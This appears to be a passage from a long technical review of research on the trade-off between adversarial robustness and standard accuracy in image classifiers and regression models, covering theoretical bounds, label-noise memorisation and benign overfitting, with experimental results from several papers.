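Training on half ordinary and half perturbed images did not avoid the loss. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, it raised standard accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.6%. On the easier MNIST digits, adversarial training barely reduced standard accuracy at small limits and reduced it by about two percentage points at the largest.

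Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training sometimes raised standard accuracy when the training set was small, most clearly on MNIST. As they added data, the benefit shrank and then turned into a loss, which led them to suspect that the loss does not come from a shortage of data.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task in which no classifier can become adversarially robust without losing accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d further features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

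With d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and p = 0.95, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for x₁.

If an adversary can change every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.06, it can subtract 2ηy from each weak feature. This moves the feature's mean from ηy to −ηy, so the weak features become indistinguishable from those of the opposite class. This change is far too small to reverse the sign of x₁. A classifier that uses the average falls from 99.9% accuracy to 0.1%, while one that uses only x₁ stays at 95%.

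Combining the features more cleverly cannot avoid the problem. Without an attack, x₁ and the weak features point to different classes in 5% of examples, and the weak features are right. An attack raises that share to 95%, and x₁ is right in those examples. These conflicting inputs look the same with or without an attack, so a classifier has to treat them the same way.

To turn this into a bound, take any classifier. Let A be the probability that it contradicts the weak features when x₁ points to the same class as they do, and B the probability that it contradicts them when x₁ points to the other class, both averaged over the two labels. Its standard error is

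pA + (1 − p)B.

Under attack, the weak features always point to the wrong class, so the classifier is right exactly when it contradicts them. The attack also swaps how often the two situations occur. Robust accuracy is therefore at most

(1 − p)A + pB.

Multiplying the standard error by p/(1 − p) gives p²A/(1 − p) + pB, which is at least as large as this expression when p is at least 1/2. Therefore, a classifier with standard accuracy of at least 1 − e has robust accuracy of at most e·p/(1 − p).

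With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% standard accuracy can have at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy, the limit is also 95%, and the classifier that uses only x₁ reaches it.

The argument uses only the classifier's predictions, so the bound covers every classifier, however flexible. Some later papers describe the bound as a result about linear classifiers, perhaps because the paper's second theorem is. In that theorem, ordinary training of a linear classifier on this task gives over 99% standard accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives p for both. Both theorems assume unlimited data, so the trade-off here does not come from a small sample or from label noise, which can also make a network fragile.

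Tsipras and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in real images, using linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels that were barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training used only the strongly correlated ones. They then applied ordinary training to the most strongly correlated pixels alone. As they added weaker pixels, standard accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell. The mechanism therefore occurs in real images, at least for linear classifiers, but this experiment does not show that a more flexible classifier would have the same trade-off.

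### When more flexibility removes the trade-off

Nakkiran (2019) begins *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* by noting that people recognise images despite small perturbations, so robust classifiers must exist. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this objection, pointing out that people are less accurate than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore.

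Nakkiran's first example has n features, each equal to the label y with probability 0.51 and to −y with probability 0.49. An adversary can change each feature by up to ½. A linear classifier that adds up the features becomes more accurate as it uses more of them, but each extra feature also lets the adversary move the sum by up to another ½. Rounding every feature to the nearer of −1 and +1 before adding removes the perturbation.

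| Features used | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy without rounding | Robust accuracy with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| 3 | 51.5% | 13% | 51.5% |
| 40,000 | Over 99.99% | 0% | Over 99.99% |

Nakkiran proves a trade-off between accuracy and adversarial robustness for linear classifiers that either use a feature with weight 1 or ignore it, but adding one nonlinear step removes the trade-off. For the linear classifiers, the error under attack plus some fixed positive power of the standard error is at least 1, so as the standard error approaches zero, the error under attack must approach 100%. The same classifiers withstand random noise of the same size as the attack.

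Rounding would not help in Tsipras and colleagues' task. Their weak features can take any value, so the original value cannot be recovered from a shifted one. The two examples therefore differ in whether the perturbed input still contains enough information to recover the label.

Rounding is a small addition to a linear classifier, so Nakkiran gives a second example in which robustness requires far more complexity. The input contains a string of random bits, and the label is a function g of those bits that is hard to compute. An extra feature in the input also encodes the label, but so faintly that a perturbation can erase it. A standard classifier reads the extra feature and is always right, but a robust classifier has to compute g, which can take time exponential in the number of bits.

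In both examples the less flexible classifier is the more fragile one, which reverses the usual view of flexibility. The examples prove only that such tasks exist. Nakkiran does not expect such hard functions to occur in nature, but suggests that g only has to be too hard for networks of the size in use.

Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020) call a classifier simple if it has few output classes, so the title of their paper, *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, does not imply the opposite conclusion. They adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 to recognise one class, such as dogs, and merged some or all of the other nine classes into a single category. They counted an attack as successful only if it moved an image into or out of the chosen class, so that networks with more categories would not score worse merely because they had more boundaries to cross. Over 20 random orderings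 of the classes, robust accuracy was highest with two categories and fell as the number rose, with little further change between six and ten. In ordinary training, by contrast, finer categories slightly improved standard accuracy.

All these networks have nearly the same number of parameters. The experiment therefore varies the task but hardly changes the range of functions the learner can fit, so it doesn't contradict Nakkiran.

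Qian and colleagues also combined ten of the two-category networks into one classifier for all ten classes. At a limit of 8/255, its standard accuracy was 80.5%, compared with 76.6% for a single ResNet-18, and its robust accuracy was 44.4%, compared with 43.2%. The combined classifier has ten times as many parameters as the single network, so in that sense it is more flexible. Part of the gain in robustness may be an artefact, because Qian and colleagues found that the ten networks' gradients point in different directions, which makes a good perturbation harder to find even if one exists. They designed attacks for the combined classifier to reduce this problem, but the measured robust accuracy still depends on the strongest attack tried.

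### How far apart the classes lie

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart images of different classes are in four image datasets. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. If two images are more than 2ε apart, changing every pixel in both by up to ε cannot make them identical.

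| Dataset | Usual limit ε | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

They set aside a handful of duplicates and very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. In every other case, the distance was more than 2ε.

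They then proved that separation of this kind makes a robust and accurate classifier possible. Suppose all possible inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest member of each class, divides these distances by r, and chooses the class with the smallest result. An unperturbed input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. After a perturbation smaller than r, it is less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the answer stays the same. The classifier is also smooth, since each output has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r.

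Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They point out that in Tsipras and colleagues' task, the classes overlap and the perturbation is as large as the difference between the class averages.

The measurements are weaker evidence than the theorem, because the theorem requires all possible inputs from opposite classes to be separated and the measurements cover only a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect close pairs to be rare enough not to matter on these test sets. A sample can look well separated even when the trade-off is unavoidable. In 50,000 examples from Tsipras and colleagues' task, with the 10,000 weak features used above, the closest two examples of opposite classes would typically differ by more than 4 in some feature, whereas the adversary can change each feature by only 0.06. With thousands of features, almost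 any two examples differ a lot in at least one of them, even if they belong to the same class. Separation in a sample guarantees that some classifier is robust on those examples, but not that it will classify new ones correctly.

Yang and colleagues found this difficulty in training. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8% of ordinary training images and about 93% of training images under attack. On test images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. The network was therefore flexible enough to be accurate and robust on its training data, which counts against Nakkiran's explanation for this benchmark. However, a function that stays robust on new images might still be harder to represent than one that is robust on the 50,000 training images.

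Adversarial training did make the network smoother. Yang and colleagues estimated that its Lipschitz constant near test images averaged 426 after ordinary training and 26 after adversarial training. They then added dropout, a form of regularisation that limits the network's freedom to fit its training data by switching off random units during training. On SVHN, this raised the adversarially trained network's standard accuracy from 91.7% to 93.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9%. The difference in robust accuracy between training and test images fell from 26 percentage points to 6. On CIFAR-10, standard accuracy rose by 1.7 points, but robust accuracy fell slightly.

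### Too little data for the number of weights

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, showed that adversarial training can lower accuracy even when a perfectly accurate and robust model exists and every label is correct. They studied linear regression with more weights than examples, where the learner takes the minimum-norm solution.

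A small case shows how adding a correctly labelled training example can do harm. Inputs have three uncorrelated components with mean zero. The true weights are (1, 0, 1), so the target is the sum of the first and third components. The first component has variance 1 and the second has variance 10. The learner starts with one training example, (0, 0, 1) with target 1, and then receives a second, (1, 1, 0), also with target 1.

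| Fit | Weights | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| First example only | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Both examples, minimum norm | (½, ½, 1) | 2.75 |
| Both examples, closest to the first fit on typical inputs | (10/11, 1/11, 1) | 0.09 |

The second example requires the first two weights to add up to 1. The minimum-norm solution splits this total equally between them, although the second component should have no weight. This causes a large error because the second component varies so much. A third independent example would reduce the error to zero by determining all the weights, and a more rigid learner that could use only the first and third components would also have no error. In this case, the error comes from flexibility and scarce data together.

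Adversarial training similarly adds constraints, because it requires the prediction to stay the same throughout a region around each training example. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) illustrates this with a true function shaped like a staircase. A standard fit draws a nearly straight line through a few points and is almost right everywhere. A robust fit has to be flat around each training point, and the smooth curve that joins the flat pieces can be badly wrong where training points are scarce. The difference in error between the two fits shrinks with more data.

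Unlabelled inputs can replace some of the missing data. In robust self-training, researchers train a standard model on the labelled examples, use it to label many unlabelled ones, and then train adversarially on both sets. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled inputs, the resulting model's standard error is never higher than the standard model's, and its robust error equals its standard error. The proof assumes that perturbations do not change the true target.

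Robust self-training, in the last row of the table, applies the same idea. The weights that satisfy all the constraints form a flat set that includes the true weights. Robust self-training moves from the standard fit to the nearest point in this set, with distance measured by how much predictions differ on typical inputs. Because the set is flat and contains the true weights, this move cannot take the fit further from them. The method needs the unlabelled inputs because they show which components vary most.

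Raghunathan and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255, with a Wide ResNet and 500,000 unlabelled images.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The extra images improved both standard and robust accuracy under adversarial training. They also improved ordinary training, so adversarial training still lowered standard accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, down from 7.9. The effect on standard accuracy also depends on the kind of perturbation. When the adversary could only rotate and shift the images, robust training without any extra images raised standard accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%.

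If scarce data fully explained the loss of accuracy from adversarial training, the loss should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10, but Tsipras and colleagues reported that adversarial training begins to reduce accuracy as data are added. The experiments used different networks, and neither could use more than CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled training images, so they do not show what would happen with unlimited data.

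In theory, adversarial robustness may or may not reduce accuracy, depending on the task. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that classify an input using labelled examples supplied with it. The two classes follow overlapping normal distributions. Except in one special case, adversarial training adds a fixed amount of error on unperturbed inputs, even with unlimited data. Raghunathan and colleagues avoid such a result by assuming that a perfectly robust and accurate model exists.

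### Choosing a point on the curve

Whatever causes the trade-off, a practitioner has to decide how much standard accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, designed a loss called TRADES that makes the decision explicit. They begin by splitting the robust error into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

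The natural error is 1 minus the standard accuracy. The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where a perturbation can change the answer.

"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" (2019) splits robust error into natural error and boundary error. In its example, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and divided into strips of width ε with alternating labels. The Bayes-optimal classifier has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every input is within ε of a boundary. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%.

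TRADES minimises the average of

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ)·max_{‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε} L(f(x), f(x′)).

The first term measures error on the unperturbed input. The second penalises any change in the prediction when the input is perturbed within the limit, whether or not the prediction is right. Ordinary adversarial training instead compares the perturbed prediction with the label. A small weight 1/λ on the second term favours standard accuracy, and a large one pushes the decision boundary away from the data. In the example with strips, the solution tends to the Bayes-optimal classifier as 1/λ approaches zero and to the constant classifier as 1/λ grows.

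Zhang and colleagues trained networks at ten values of the weight, with a limit of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.031 on CIFAR-10.

| Weight 1/λ | CIFAR-10 standard | CIFAR-10 robust | MNIST standard | MNIST robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 99.4% | 91.1% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

On CIFAR-10, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of standard accuracy as the weight increases. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 percentage points of robust accuracy and lowers standard accuracy by about 4 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds only 6 points of robust accuracy and lowers standard accuracy by about 5.

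The second term is a form of regularisation, since it limits how sharply the fitted function can change near the data. The curve is therefore consistent with the view that a less constrained network is more accurate but easier to attack, though it covers only one network, one dataset and one training method. Raghunathan and colleagues moved the whole curve when they added their unlabelled images to TRADES, which raised standard accuracy from 84.0% to 89.7% and robust accuracy from 55.4% to 63.1%.

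In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) try to improve the trade-off between standard and robust accuracy without extra data. They studied training images that a network classifies correctly but misclassifies after a perturbation only a tenth of the usual size. Using weaker perturbations for these images during training raised standard accuracy and hardly changed robust accuracy, so their method, RAAT, does this. RAAT also makes two altered copies of each image and perturbs them. It penalizes the network when its prediction for a blend of the perturbed copies differs from the same blend of its predictions for the copies before perturbation.

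With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, RAAT reached 83.7% standard accuracy and 47.9% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a widely used set of strong attacks. Ordinary adversarial training reached 82.9% and 46.7%, and TRADES reached 79.7% and 47.6%. RAAT beat the best earlier method in the comparison by less than 0.3 points on each measure, about the size of the variation between training runs. With a larger Wide ResNet, RAAT matched ordinary adversarial training's standard accuracy of 87.5% and had 0.8 points higher robust accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues got 95.2% standard accuracy from the same architecture with non-adversarial training, so most of the loss in standard accuracy remains. The networks with the best current robust accuracy are larger than those tested here.

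### Robust boundaries with no limit on flexibility

A final group of results concerns how much accuracy a robust classifier must lose when it can have any decision boundary. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) compare the Bayes-optimal classifier to the one with the lowest possible error under attack. There are two classes, and either classifier can label any region of the input space as positive.

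They prove that within any bounded part of the input space, the Hausdorff distance between the two positive regions is at most a constant times ε if the Bayes-optimal boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if the boundary may have corners. The Hausdorff distance is the farthest that any point of either region lies from the other region.

The two rates come from a trade-off at the point where the robust boundary is farthest from the Bayes-optimal one, at a distance D. One class is more likely than the other there, by an amount proportional to D, so moving the boundary back would reduce ordinary errors in proportion to D. Leaving it there keeps it straighter, which puts fewer inputs within reach of an attack, and this benefit is proportional to ε times the curvature. The best robust boundary balances the two. Near a smooth Bayes-optimal boundary, the curvature at the farthest point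 is limited, so D is proportional to ε. At a corner, the robust boundary cuts across in an arc with a radius of roughly D and a curvature of about 1/D, so D is proportional to ε/D, and therefore to √ε.

Morris and colleagues contrast this with earlier results for simple classifiers, including the bound of Tsipras and colleagues. That bound also covers flexible classifiers, but the two results are compatible because they apply under different conditions. Morris and colleagues fix the task and consider small ε, with a constant that depends on the task. In the task Tsipras and colleagues use, which has many weak features, the trade-off appears once ε reaches the difference between the class averages, and that difference is tiny when there are many features. The first feature in that task also takes only two values, whereas Morris and colleagues assume that inputs vary continuously and that the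 balance between the classes shifts steadily across the boundary.

Their theorem limits how far the boundary moves, but it doesn't limit the loss of standard accuracy. The number of predictions that change depends on how many inputs lie in the region the boundary moves through, so a small shift can change more predictions than a large one.

Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite training sets, which needs about ε^(−Cd) examples in d dimensions, with C between 1.5 and 3. The √ε bound needs C = 1.5, and the stronger bound needs C just above 2. For ε = 0.1 and ten dimensions, the full range of C gives 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ examples. They think these numbers are partly a result of their method of proof, and estimate that the stronger bound should need only slightly more than ε^(−d) examples, or about 10¹⁰ here. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so even the lower estimate is far beyond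 any possible dataset. Unless images have a much simpler structure than the proof assumes, a learner flexible enough to represent the best robust boundary is not guaranteed to find it.

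## Memorised noise, smoothness and the number of parameters, 2020 to 2026

Wrong training labels make a classifier more vulnerable to adversarial attack, although it can be vulnerable even if every label was correct. The regions where a model has memorised a wrong label may be too small to affect standard accuracy, but an attacker can exploit any one of them that a small change to an input can reach.

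### Memorised labels as targets

Suppose all inputs fall into 100 equally common clusters. Each cluster contains a single class and is so narrow that a permitted perturbation can turn any input into any other in the same cluster. If 1% of labels are wrong, 76,000 training examples are enough to put at least one wrong label in every cluster with 95% probability. Every input can then be perturbed into one that a model fitting all its training labels gets wrong, so the model's robust accuracy is zero. Its standard accuracy can still be 100%, because it only has to be wrong at the mislabelled training inputs.

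*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this for any classifier that fits its training data perfectly. The number of examples required grows slightly faster than the number of clusters and is inversely proportional to the noise rate.

They tested the idea on a toy task made from two MNIST images, a zero and a one. Each of the 4,000 training examples was a copy of one of these images with random noise added to every pixel. They flipped a share of the labels, trained a four-layer network, and attacked it with perturbations of up to 64/255 per pixel. When the pixel noise was weak, the copies were so alike that the network could not fit the wrong labels, and both its test error and its adversarial error stayed low. With stronger pixel noise, it fitted every label. At the highest level of pixel noise, test error stayed close to zero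 over a range of rates of label flipping, while adversarial error rose sharply.

A convolutional network showed the same difference on the full MNIST dataset. Its adversarial error rose sharply with the share of random labels, while its ordinary test error rose much more slowly. The effect also appeared on CIFAR-10, with far smaller perturbations. The curves for DenseNet121, a 121-layer image network, show adversarial error reaching about 80% at a noise rate of 10% when perturbations were limited to 0.004 per pixel, or about one brightness level in 255. At a noise rate of 70%, a limit of 0.001 was enough to reach about the same error, though ordinary mistakes must account for part of it.

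The theorem does not fully explain these results. In the toy task with strong pixel noise, a test image differs from every training image by much more than 64/255 in some pixels, so an attacker cannot turn it into a mislabelled training image. The network must have extended the wrong labels well beyond the mislabelled images. Sanyal and colleagues found signs of this in the network's last hidden layer, where most adversarial examples lay close to training images with the same wrong label. Adversarial examples were far rarer early in training, when the network had learned the correct labels but not yet the wrong ones. This suggests that stopping training early protects against attacks as well as ordinary errors.

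A less flexible learner can avoid the problem because it cannot fit the noise. Sanyal and colleagues construct a task in which each input is a number close to an integer, and its class depends on certain binary digits of that integer. One learner can use only rules about binary digits, so it must give all numbers near the same integer the same label. When the training labels near an integer conflict, it does best by following the majority, which makes it accurate and robust. The other learner can label any collection of intervals as positive. It can fit every wrong label with a tiny interval and still have no ordinary test error, but at least 10% of inputs are then vulnerable to attack.

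### What adversarial training leaves unfitted

Adversarial training discourages a network from fitting isolated wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's training images. An ordinary network fitted all the labels. An adversarially trained network failed to fit 997 training examples, 994 of which had random labels.

Almost all the labels the network did not fit were therefore noise, so adversarial training reduced memorisation. But 15% of MNIST is 9,000 images, and the network still fitted the great majority of the random labels, only a tenth of which would be right by chance.

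Adversarial training also leaves some correct labels unfitted, because an unusual picture of a cat can be hard to distinguish from a mislabelled picture of something else. On CIFAR-10, it lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on its own unperturbed training images from 99.98% to 86.03% at the largest perturbation limit tested, far more than labelling errors could account for. Sanyal and colleagues found pairs of very similar images, one an unusual training image and the other a test image, that the adversarially trained network misclassified and an ordinary network classified correctly. The failure to fit unusual training images explains part of the drop in standard accuracy under adversarial training.

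Removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust. Sanyal and colleagues argue that ordinary training also harms robustness, because it produces decision boundaries that are too simple. Nakkiran makes a similar argument about simplicity.

### A law for any distribution, and natural mistakes

The clusters in the theorem are a strong assumption. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, remove it. Take any region that contains a share s of the inputs, and let N be the number of balls, each with a radius of half the perturbation limit, needed to cover it. If the noise rate is η and the number of training examples is at least

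(8N/(sη))·log(2N/δ),

then with probability 1 − δ every classifier that fits the data has an adversarial error of at least s/4.

N can be enormous in high dimensions. Covering all possible MNIST-sized images at a limit of 0.2 takes more than 10⁵⁰⁰ balls, so the law guarantees nothing about a training set of 60,000 unless the images occupy a much smaller region. Paleka and Sanyal prove that no general law can do much better. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, some classifier can fit 1.01^d noisy examples with an adversarial error that approaches zero as d grows. That is about 19 trillion examples when d is 3,072.

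The strong effect of label noise in experiments must therefore come partly from the structure of the data or from how networks fit them. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate the second possibility with data that lie along a line in a plane. A classifier can fit a mislabelled point on the line by making a tiny exception there and be right everywhere else. It can also make the exception T-shaped, narrow where it crosses the line and wide above it. Both classifiers are accurate on the line, but with the T-shaped exception an attacker can push many correctly classified points up into the top of the T. Trained networks may make similar exceptions, because the data do little to constrain a network's behaviour outside the region they occupy.

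The kind of labelling error also affects how easily a network can be attacked. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet34 networks on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that people had relabelled, with about 9% and 40% of labels wrong respectively, until the networks fitted every training label. Networks trained with random errors at the same rates were easier to attack than those trained with the human errors. On CIFAR-10, the network that had fitted the human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels.

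Their explanation is that people make more mistakes on unusual images, which have few neighbours. In a simple example, half of all inputs belong to ten common groups and the other half to 10,000 rare ones, and an attacker can move an input anywhere within its group but not into another. A training set of 1,000 examples has 100 wrong labels. If the errors are random, about 50 fall in the common groups, roughly five in each, and half of all inputs become vulnerable. If all 100 fall in rare groups, they affect at most 1% of those groups, or 0.5% of inputs. Consistent with this explanation, the images people mislabelled in CIFAR-10 were ones that networks tend to get right only after training on them.

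Experiments with random label noise, including most of those on networks, may therefore overstate how much real labelling errors contribute to adversarial fragility. Paleka and Sanyal also show that random errors are nearly as harmful as errors placed by an adversary. If the perturbations are twice as large and there is somewhat more training data, random label flips are guaranteed to cause at least half the adversarial error that the worst placement would.

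### Linear regression with vanishing error and diverging fragility

The excess risk from fitting noise can be calculated for minimum-norm linear regression. In the earlier example of benign overfitting, with 1,000 training examples, ten strong directions of variance 1 and 100,000 weak ones of variance 0.0001, fitting all of the noise adds only about 0.02σ² to the excess risk.

The variances of the weak directions add up to 10, so the weak part of a training input has a length of about √10. To correct an error of size e at one example, the model adds a weight vector of length e/√10 along that example's weak part. The 1,000 corrections are nearly perpendicular, so the squared length of their sum is about 1,000σ²/10, or 100σ². Fitting the noise therefore adds a weight vector of length about 10σ.

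An attacker who moves an input by 0.1 along this vector, about 2% of a typical input's length, shifts the prediction by σ. The squared shift is 50 times the excess risk without an attack. A random disturbance of the same length typically shifts the prediction by only 0.003σ. Ordinary least squares on the ten strong directions alone is a much more rigid model. Its noise vector would have length 0.1σ, so an attack of the same size along that vector would shift the prediction by a hundredth as much.

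Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that this sensitivity grows without limit as data accumulate. Let T be the total variance of the weak directions. The model recovers about n/(n + T) of a true weight in a strong direction, so it learns the signal only if T becomes small relative to n. But as T/n shrinks, the squared length of the noise vector, which is about nσ²/T, tends to infinity. The condition that lets ordinary risk vanish therefore makes adversarial risk diverge for any fixed perturbation size.

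This result depends on noise in the targets. If the targets are exact, the minimum-norm solution is a projection of the true weights, so its norm can't exceed theirs and its output is no more sensitive to changes in the input than the true function's.

Regularisation helps only in some cases. Hao and Zhang prove that when the input variances and the true weights both fall off slowly, any ridge penalty strong enough to keep adversarial risk bounded makes ordinary risk shrink far more slowly than it does for the interpolating solution. When the variances and weights fall off quickly, a model can achieve low risk of both kinds by keeping the strong directions and dropping the rest. Hao and Zhang also extend the divergence of adversarial risk to very wide two-layer networks in the regime where the neural tangent kernel describes their training.

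### The largest noise an attacker can reach

These results don't show whether a better way of interpolating could avoid the damage. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, answer this question for a broad class of regression problems by finding the lowest adversarial risk that any interpolating method can achieve.

Inputs are spread fairly evenly over a unit cube in d dimensions, and the true function f* has a smoothness β, where β = 1 roughly means a bounded slope. An attacker may move each test input by up to r. The adversarial risk of a fitted function f̂ is the expected value of the largest (f̂(x′) − f*(x))² over all permitted x′. When a method has to cope with the hardest function of a given smoothness, the lowest achievable risk is of order

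r^(2·min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β + d)).

The first term arises because the true function's value changes when its input changes. The second term is the usual error of learning a function from n noisy examples.

Peng and Yang then consider only methods whose predictions come within δ of every training target, where δ = 0 means exact interpolation. With ξᵢ for the noise in the target at training point Xᵢ, the lowest achievable risk gains a third term:

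∫ E[ max over all Xᵢ within r of x of (|ξᵢ| − δ)₊² ] dx.

The subscript + replaces negative values with zero. Suppose the true function is zero everywhere. The target at Xᵢ is then the noise ξᵢ, so a function that comes within δ of the target is wrong by at least |ξᵢ| − δ. The attacker moves the test input to whichever training point in reach has the largest noise. The bound does not depend on what the function does between training points, so no architecture or training method can get below it. Peng and Yang also show that a good smoother, altered only in tiny neighbourhoods of the training points, attains the bound up to constant factors.

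If the noise is normally distributed, the largest noise among the training points in reach has a median size of 0.67σ for one point, 1.8σ for ten and 2.7σ for a hundred. The table shows roughly how many training points are in reach when each coordinate can move by r = 0.05, and the median size of the largest noise among them.

| Input dimensions | In reach, n = 1,000 | Largest noise | In reach, n = 10,000 | Largest noise |
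|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.7σ | 1,000 | 3.4σ |
| 2 | 10 | 1.8σ | 100 | 2.7σ |
| 3 | 1 | 0.67σ | 10 | 1.8σ |
| 10 | Almost never any | – | Almost never any | – |

More training data therefore makes an interpolating model easier to attack, because the attacker has more points to choose from. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. The adversarial risk of a close fit stops shrinking once the attacker can reach about one training point, and then grows like the logarithm of the number within reach. Since the true function is bounded, always predicting zero eventually has lower risk than the close fit. Adding dimensions has the opposite effect to adding data, because it spreads the training points out.

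The damage can begin at very small perturbations. For a function of bounded slope in one dimension, with n = 1,000 and constants ignored, an attack begins to raise the best achievable risk when r is about 0.1. For interpolating methods, the threshold is about 0.00001.

A method can avoid the extra penalty only if it fits the data loosely, with an allowed error δ that grows at least in proportion to √(log n). The largest of n noise values grows at the same rate, so a method that leaves errors of that size has hardly fitted the noise at all. This exception therefore does little to support interpolation.

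### Simulations and a network trained for too long

Peng and Yang simulated the effect in one dimension with 80 training points, noise of variance 0.5 and inputs between −2 and 2. The table gives the median risk over 100 repetitions for the true function x³ − x.

| Method | No attack | r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial smoother | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same smoother, moved to within 0.91 of each target | 0.072 | 0.203 |
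| Same smoother, moved to within 0.3 of each target | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Singular-kernel smoother (interpolates) | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| One nearest neighbour | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Minimum-norm ReLU network (interpolates) | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three methods differ only at the 80 training points, so they are equally accurate on ordinary inputs. Under attack, however, the one that fits the training data most closely has three times the plain smoother's risk. The singular-kernel smoother is a benign interpolator, and its ordinary risk is only slightly higher than the plain smoother's.

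For another function, with r = 0.1, increasing the training set from 80 to 300 points lowered the smoother's adversarial risk from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the singular-kernel smoother's from 1.233 to 2.246. The number of training points within reach rose from about four to about 15.

Peng and Yang also trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the fuel economy of 392 cars, using 300 of them for training. With two inputs, weight and horsepower, training for 1,000 passes instead of 30 raised the median test error by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. With an attack of r = 0.1, the error more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. The extra flexibility from longer training therefore reduced robustness much more than accuracy. Under attack, the best point to stop training was after about 20 passes instead of 30. With all the features as inputs, the adversarial error increased less, as the theory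 predicts for higher dimensions, but the additional features also carry information about fuel economy.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Peng and Yang's bound does not involve the number of parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, ask how many a model needs to fit noisy data without becoming steep. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n examples in d dimensions with a training error below the noise variance by a fixed margin. They prove that its Lipschitz constant is then at least of order

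√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. The parameters must not be astronomically large, and the inputs must satisfy a condition called isoperimetry, or be a mixture of groups that do. Isoperimetry means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value at almost all inputs, as happens for points spread evenly over a sphere in many dimensions.

The proof works by counting functions. A function with Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant on most inputs, so the probability that it fits the noise at n random points by chance is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can produce only about exp(p) noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For any of them to fit the noise, p must be at least about nd/L². Rearranging gives the law, that L must be at least about √(nd/p).

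CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. Ignoring constant factors, the bound on the Lipschitz constant is about 10 with 1.5 million parameters and about 1 with 154 million. If inputs have length 1 and targets lie between −1 and 1, a Lipschitz constant of 10 means that a perturbation of length 0.1 could be enough to change a prediction from 1 to 0. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, the perturbation would have to be as long as the input. By the usual rule of thumb, about 50,000 parameters would be enough to fit the data, so a smooth fit takes about d times as many.

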